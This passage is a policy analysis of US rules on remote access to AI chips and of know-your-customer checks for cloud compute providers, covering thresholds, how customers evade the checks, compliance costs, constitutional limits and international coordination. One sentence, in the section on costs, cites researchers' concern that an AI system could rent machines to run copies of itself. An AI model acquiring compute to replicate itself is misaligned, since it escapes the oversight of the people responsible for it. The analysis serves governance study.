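Suppose a Norwegian company owns 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a firm whose parent is in Shenzhen. Those 700 chips total about 11.1 million TPP, so no licence is needed. Renting the firm another 100 would raise the total to about 12.7 million and require a licence, even though the chips reached Norway long before. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that such a change of use counts whether or not the chips' current holder took part in the original sale.

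Splitting the order between two sites would not necessarily avoid the licence requirement, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. The Norwegian company would still need a licence if it rented out 400 chips in Oslo and 400 in a linked data centre in Bergen. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating out the machines that serve customers from the listed countries.

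Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS would mainly punish them by cutting off their supply of new chips, which would matter most to operators planning to expand.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A provider may therefore need to know who owns a large Chinese customer and what that customer is running.

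The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### Data centres inside the United States

The new licence requirement does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a Virginia data centre. The rule refers to data centres "wherever located", but it requires a licence only to export a chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country. An American company that buys a chip and installs it in Virginia does none of these things.

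The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also describes the rule as aimed at data centres abroad. The rule's introduction refers repeatedly to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres, and the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the aim is to stop circumvention through data centres in third countries. Neither document expressly exempts American sites, so the conclusion that the rule does not cover them rests on how export law defines the regulated transactions.

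Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider would have had to verify the identity of the Chinese customer in Virginia and report any covered training. Because that proposal is unfinished, large Chinese customers face closer scrutiny in Norway than in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit power to control foreigners' remote access to restricted chips. The House passed it in January 2026, but it is not known to have become law.

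### Why an export licence leads to customer checks

BIS regulates the chips rather than the rental because it advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows this position without overturning it entirely. Renting out a chip is still not an export, but a planned rental can now determine whether the supplier needs a licence for the chip.

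Companies need to check their customers because of how export law defines "knowledge". The term includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by never asking who will use a data centre, and the data centre's operator can't ignore signs that a Singaporean customer has a Chinese parent. BIS expects both to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control.

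The remote-access control is still much narrower than a general know-your-customer duty. An operator has to find out enough to tell whether a customer belongs to a listed country. Once it has good reason to believe that the customer is, say, French, it has to do nothing more under the control, such as ask about the customer's plans or report a large training run. The rule could therefore help enforce restrictions on China, but the government would learn little from it about dangerous models developed elsewhere.

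BIS had already used the phrase "Know Your Customer" in a January 2026 Federal Register rule on selling certain chips to China. To get a licence, the exporter must certify that the recipient will use "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The buyer in China must carry out these checks as a condition of that one sale.

### How the thresholds compare

Biden's order set thresholds for both the total operations used to train a model and the speed of the cluster, while the two export rules set them only for the speed of the chips. The table converts each threshold into a number of H100s and gives the time that many chips would need to perform 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers at 34% of full speed.

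| Rule | Threshold | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, reports on foreign customers (revoked) | 10^26 operations, on a cluster of 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 34 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule, promise sent to BIS before shipment (rescinded) | 253,000,000 TPP | 16,000 | 7 months |
| November 2026 rule, licence (in force) | 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | 12 years |

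For the last row, dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, of which 34% is about 2.6 × 10^17. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 390 million seconds, or a little over 12 years.

The current threshold is therefore far lower than the one in Biden's order, but 760 chips are still enough to train a strong model. The model underlying DeepSeek's R1 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on chips with roughly the same arithmetic speed as H100s, and 760 H100s could match that in about five months. A Chinese company just below the threshold could do a training run of that size without its provider needing a licence.

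The threshold is also easy to apply, because an operator knows from its contracts how many chips each customer rents and does not have to estimate utilisation or count operations. But the threshold does not depend on how long the chips are rented, so a company that rents 1,000 chips for a week is over it, while one that rents 700 for several years is not.

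## How well would the checks work, and what would they cost?

Know-your-customer checks would probably work against a large company that rents chips openly from an American provider, and they would cost little if the law applied only to such companies. They would be much less effective against anyone who hides their identity by renting through other firms, owns their machines or uses smuggled chips. The evidence comes partly from banking, which has used such checks for decades, and partly from Chinese organisations that have rented chips they could not freely buy.

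### Chinese customers on American chips

In 2024, Reuters found in Chinese procurement records that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Shipping either chip to the university would have required a US licence, but renting them was legal. The university bought its access through an intermediary.

The purchase was tiny by the standards of frontier training. At $5 per chip-hour, $28,000 rents one H100 for less than eight months, enough for less than a ten-thousandth of 10^26 operations, so Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered it. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required someone to record the university's identity, but not to refuse it an account. The case shows that the gap in the export controls was real, but not that anyone used it for something dangerous.

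A Malaysian case was much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with 4.8 petabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases, to train an AI model on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, three times the number of H100s that now triggers the licence requirement. The company had rented the servers through a Malaysian firm that had three Malaysian directors and was owned by an offshore holding company. A provider that checked only the directors' passports would have found no link to China.

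Some suppliers specialise in providing computing power to Chinese companies from abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, does this from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). US officials also suspect it of diverting the chips themselves to China, where no cloud provider's checks would cover them.

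Diversion may be happening on a very large scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That much power would run about a million H100s, allowing 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and cooling.

The public evidence for the estimate is suggestive but far from conclusive. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap mainly shows that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may export. Shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, so Nanos and colleagues infer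 that a good share of the servers contain AI chips. Their total also depends on private data that outsiders can't check. Even if the true figure is a fraction of theirs, a good deal of Chinese training could still run on machines that no American company rents out.

### Evasion and weak enforcement

American banks largely ignored their reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, while regulators were not enforcing them. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim report that banks began filing many more reports afterward, and that their customers became more evasive.

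One form of evasion was "structuring". Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people spread their money over several days or accounts. Congress eventually made this a crime. A customer renting computing power could similarly divide a large project among several providers. If Fernhill, the hypothetical start-up with 16,000 H100s, split its work equally among four companies, each would see a quarter of the operations, too few to reach the 50% warning.

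Dividing the work among providers is technically harder than using one tightly connected cluster, which developers prefer, although newer methods of training across distant sites reduce the difficulty. Recording the rate of use, as Heim and colleagues suggest, would also help detect divided work. Each of Fernhill's four providers would still see 4,000 chips running at once, an unusual order, long before the total use became suspicious.

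The providers would have to share information to discover that the four orders belong together, and American antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed, or Congress to pass a law protecting such sharing. They are somewhat encouraged that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

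But this method finds only matching entries. If Fernhill used a different shell company (one that exists mainly on paper) for each contract, the customer names would all differ. The providers would have to match the beneficial owners instead, whom shell companies conceal. The federal register that Egan and Heim counted on no longer covers American companies. Their other suggestion, that government investigators examine some customers directly, is more promising because few customers need so much compute. A team of investigators might be able to examine a few dozen AI developers this way, though it could not do the same for millions of bank accounts.

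Better customer records also help only if the government is willing to act on them. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Yet in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

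### Developers that are also providers

Most leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with companies that do. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google as examples. Google also builds its own models on its own machines.

A know-your-customer check adds nothing when a cloud provider is its own customer, because its identity is already known. The government still lacks an independent account of what the company is training. Heim and colleagues propose that internal use should count like any other, which would close the legal gap but leave the company reporting on itself. To verify its reports, a regulator would need inspectors or outside auditors.

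Partnerships create a milder version of the problem. A provider may be slow to report a partner whose growth it profits from, or may take an interest in a rival's plans. Provider checks would add little to the second risk because a provider already knows how many chips each customer has ordered, but sharing that information among providers would add more. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining these partnerships in 2024. Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, since they would apply only to providers with large-scale AI infrastructure and to jobs costing tens of millions of dollars or more. Those limits reasonably address worries about burdens on small firms, but they don't resolve the conflict of interest.

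Foreign providers are even harder to reach. Heim and colleagues' list of the largest compute providers includes ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and a US rule on cloud companies would have little effect on their data centres in China. Chinese companies may also build their own data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, which Nanos and colleagues say is not illegal. They would then have no cloud provider to check them.

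### Thresholds that go out of date

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, the European Union AI Act's threshold for models that may pose "systemic risk". Far fewer had passed 10^26. GPT-4 had been the first to reach 10^25, in 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26.

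These figures overstate the number of customers a provider would have to check, because one developer may train several models and some developers use their own machines. Even so, a threshold that applied to a handful of companies in 2023 would soon apply to dozens.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, performance that takes 10^26 training operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, or 1.25 × 10^25.

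Because of these two trends, regulators would have to raise the threshold to keep the scheme small as more companies pass 10^26, but lower it to keep covering models of the same ability. No single threshold can do both, though Egan and Heim's regular reviews let officials choose between these aims. A rising threshold would be enough to give early warning of the most capable new models, since those will probably still need the most compute. But a compute threshold would keep a known dangerous ability out of the wrong hands for only a few years.

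### What the checks would cost

Such duties can become expensive, as they have for banks. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, estimated that financial-crime compliance cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, and institutions worldwide $274.1 billion. The estimate covers much more than identity checks. Most of the cost falls on the regulated companies rather than on FinCEN, whose 2024 budget was $229 million, including funding for 350 staff.

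Bank compliance is expensive mainly because banks have so many customers. Egan and Heim argue that a high compute threshold would affect few customers of a few large providers, which can afford the work. Even an extravagant $1 million spent on checking Fernhill would be about 0.3% of the $346 million that Fernhill pays in rent over 180 days.

The reply does not help the 2024 proposal, which would apply to every foreign customer, however small. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel drawn from the communications and technology industries, had criticised such blanket checks in 2023. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Information Technology Industry Council commented in 2021 on the order behind the proposal, and *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) cites them on how hackers can get around an identity check. Hackers can lie, use stolen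 documents, hide behind a shell company or buy access to an account that has already passed. If so, honest customers would bear most of the burden while many hackers got through. These tricks are harder for a frontier developer to use, because stolen identity documents would not show where $346 million came from.

Small accounts may still deserve some attention. Egan and Heim mention that an AI system could rent machines for itself, for instance to run copies of itself, and they want providers to make sure that a real legal entity is behind each account. A model might need only a few chips for this. As a compromise, they suggest light checks on everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. The light checks would bring back part of the cost that the threshold was meant to avoid.

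#### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

The new export rule has had large effects within weeks. Citing CNBC, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that companies selling Nvidia's chips had told "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI computing capacity, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Nvidia itself had let customers use up to half of their chips for Chinese companies. Thousands of its B300 chips had come up for resale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and B300 rental prices had fallen about 7% in a month.

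Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported in AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold.

These losses come mostly from restricting Chinese customers rather than identifying them, so they are a poor guide to what a know-your-customer duty alone would cost. The sellers' response is more relevant. The rule still allows some rentals to Chinese companies, but the sellers refuse to supply any provider with Chinese customers. A company that risks heavy penalties for a mistake may find it cheaper to turn away a whole nationality than to examine each customer. Any scheme that requires providers to report customers with "significant ties" to a country of concern could also lead them to turn away legitimate customers.

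Commerce issued the rule without prior notice and comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable" and advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites.

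There is also a strategic drawback. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to keep running finished models abroad but move training to China. Egan and Heim feared that a ban would push training there. If SemiAnalysis is right, the United States will have made Chinese training more difficult but also harder to observe.

### Privacy and the US Constitution

Lu, then a law student at Stanford, examined whether an American court would allow this kind of monitoring. She concluded that a court would probably let the government demand names, payments and hours of use from providers, but probably not the contents of encrypted files.

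The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It binds a private company only when the company acts as the government's agent. Several appeals courts have held that internet companies were not agents when they chose to scan for images of child abuse, even though the law required them to report what they found. Lu thinks cloud providers would not be agents under the 2024 proposal either, because it asked them to report only training they knew about. A duty to search customers' files would be much more likely to make them agents.

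A second legal argument for collecting billing data rests on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The Supreme Court held in that case that the Constitution did not protect the telephone numbers a person dialled, because the caller had given them to the telephone company, which recorded them for ordinary business purposes. Lu expects courts to treat records of purchased compute the same way.

Lu argues that encrypted content is different because a customer who keeps the only key is like someone who locks a briefcase before leaving it with another person. Courts have not settled the point. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing a letter in a foreign language, which does not prevent the police from trying to read it. Lu's side replies that nobody can learn or guess a modern key. The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital records since 2001. In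 *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to treat a phone's location history as information its owner had freely given away.

Lu says less about readings that fall between billing and content, such as a chip's power draw, which a classifier can use to infer what a customer is doing. The closest precedent is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which she discusses for another reason. The Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they used a thermal imager to detect heat from inside a house. The comparison is imperfect because a cloud provider is measuring its own machines, not a home. Readings the provider already takes to run its service look fairly safe, but the argument from *Smith* weakens if it installs new sensors only because a regulator told it to.

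The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are more lenient when the compelled speech is commercial, factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and Lu thinks a report that a customer used a certain number of chips for 90 days would qualify. The 2024 proposal went further, covering models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider might have to judge a model's abilities without being able to see the model, and Lu thinks courts could scrutinise a duty to report such opinions more strictly.

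Lu's most contested claim is that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would also be compelled speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts decided. Some scholars object that purely functional code expresses nothing. Lu replies that encryption is part of the providers' public promise of privacy.

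Lu's strongest objections are to attempts to verify what a customer is building. They do not apply to Egan and Heim's scheme, because it does not require providers to decrypt anything. Lu accepts that keeping monitoring within safe limits may make it less useful, since regulators would receive less information.

### International standards and access to chips

A customer who dislikes American checks can rent from a provider in another country, so Heim and colleagues consider it essential that many countries adopt them. They also warn that new duties could make American providers less attractive to foreign governments, which may not want the US government to learn how they use the cloud.

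The banking model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989. It publishes 40 recommendations, which members write into their own laws, and lists countries that fail to meet its standards. Members apply extra checks to customers from those countries. A separate network, the Egmont Group, lets 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. A similar body for compute could help two countries discover that one customer had divided its work between them.

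Egan and Heim expected to need different arguments for different allies. In 2023 they thought Japan would respond more to national security than to AI safety, Britain would worry about burdens on innovation, and the European Union might be weary of negotiating after its AI Act. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed applying stronger pressure by selling the most advanced American chips only to buyers who agree to minimum standards.

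The November 2026 rule includes a threat of this kind. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lists possible consequences, including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. But Washington wrote these terms alone, and they concern China's access to chips rather than safety. American partners and industry had both protested against the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, and China has already threatened countermeasures against the new rule.

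Conditions on chip access would be most persuasive if allies had helped write them and American providers also had to meet them. The United States could not currently offer such terms, because it has no general know-your-customer duty of its own. The leverage from chip access also weakens as other countries learn to make competitive chips, so a government that wants to trade access for common standards has a reason to do it early.
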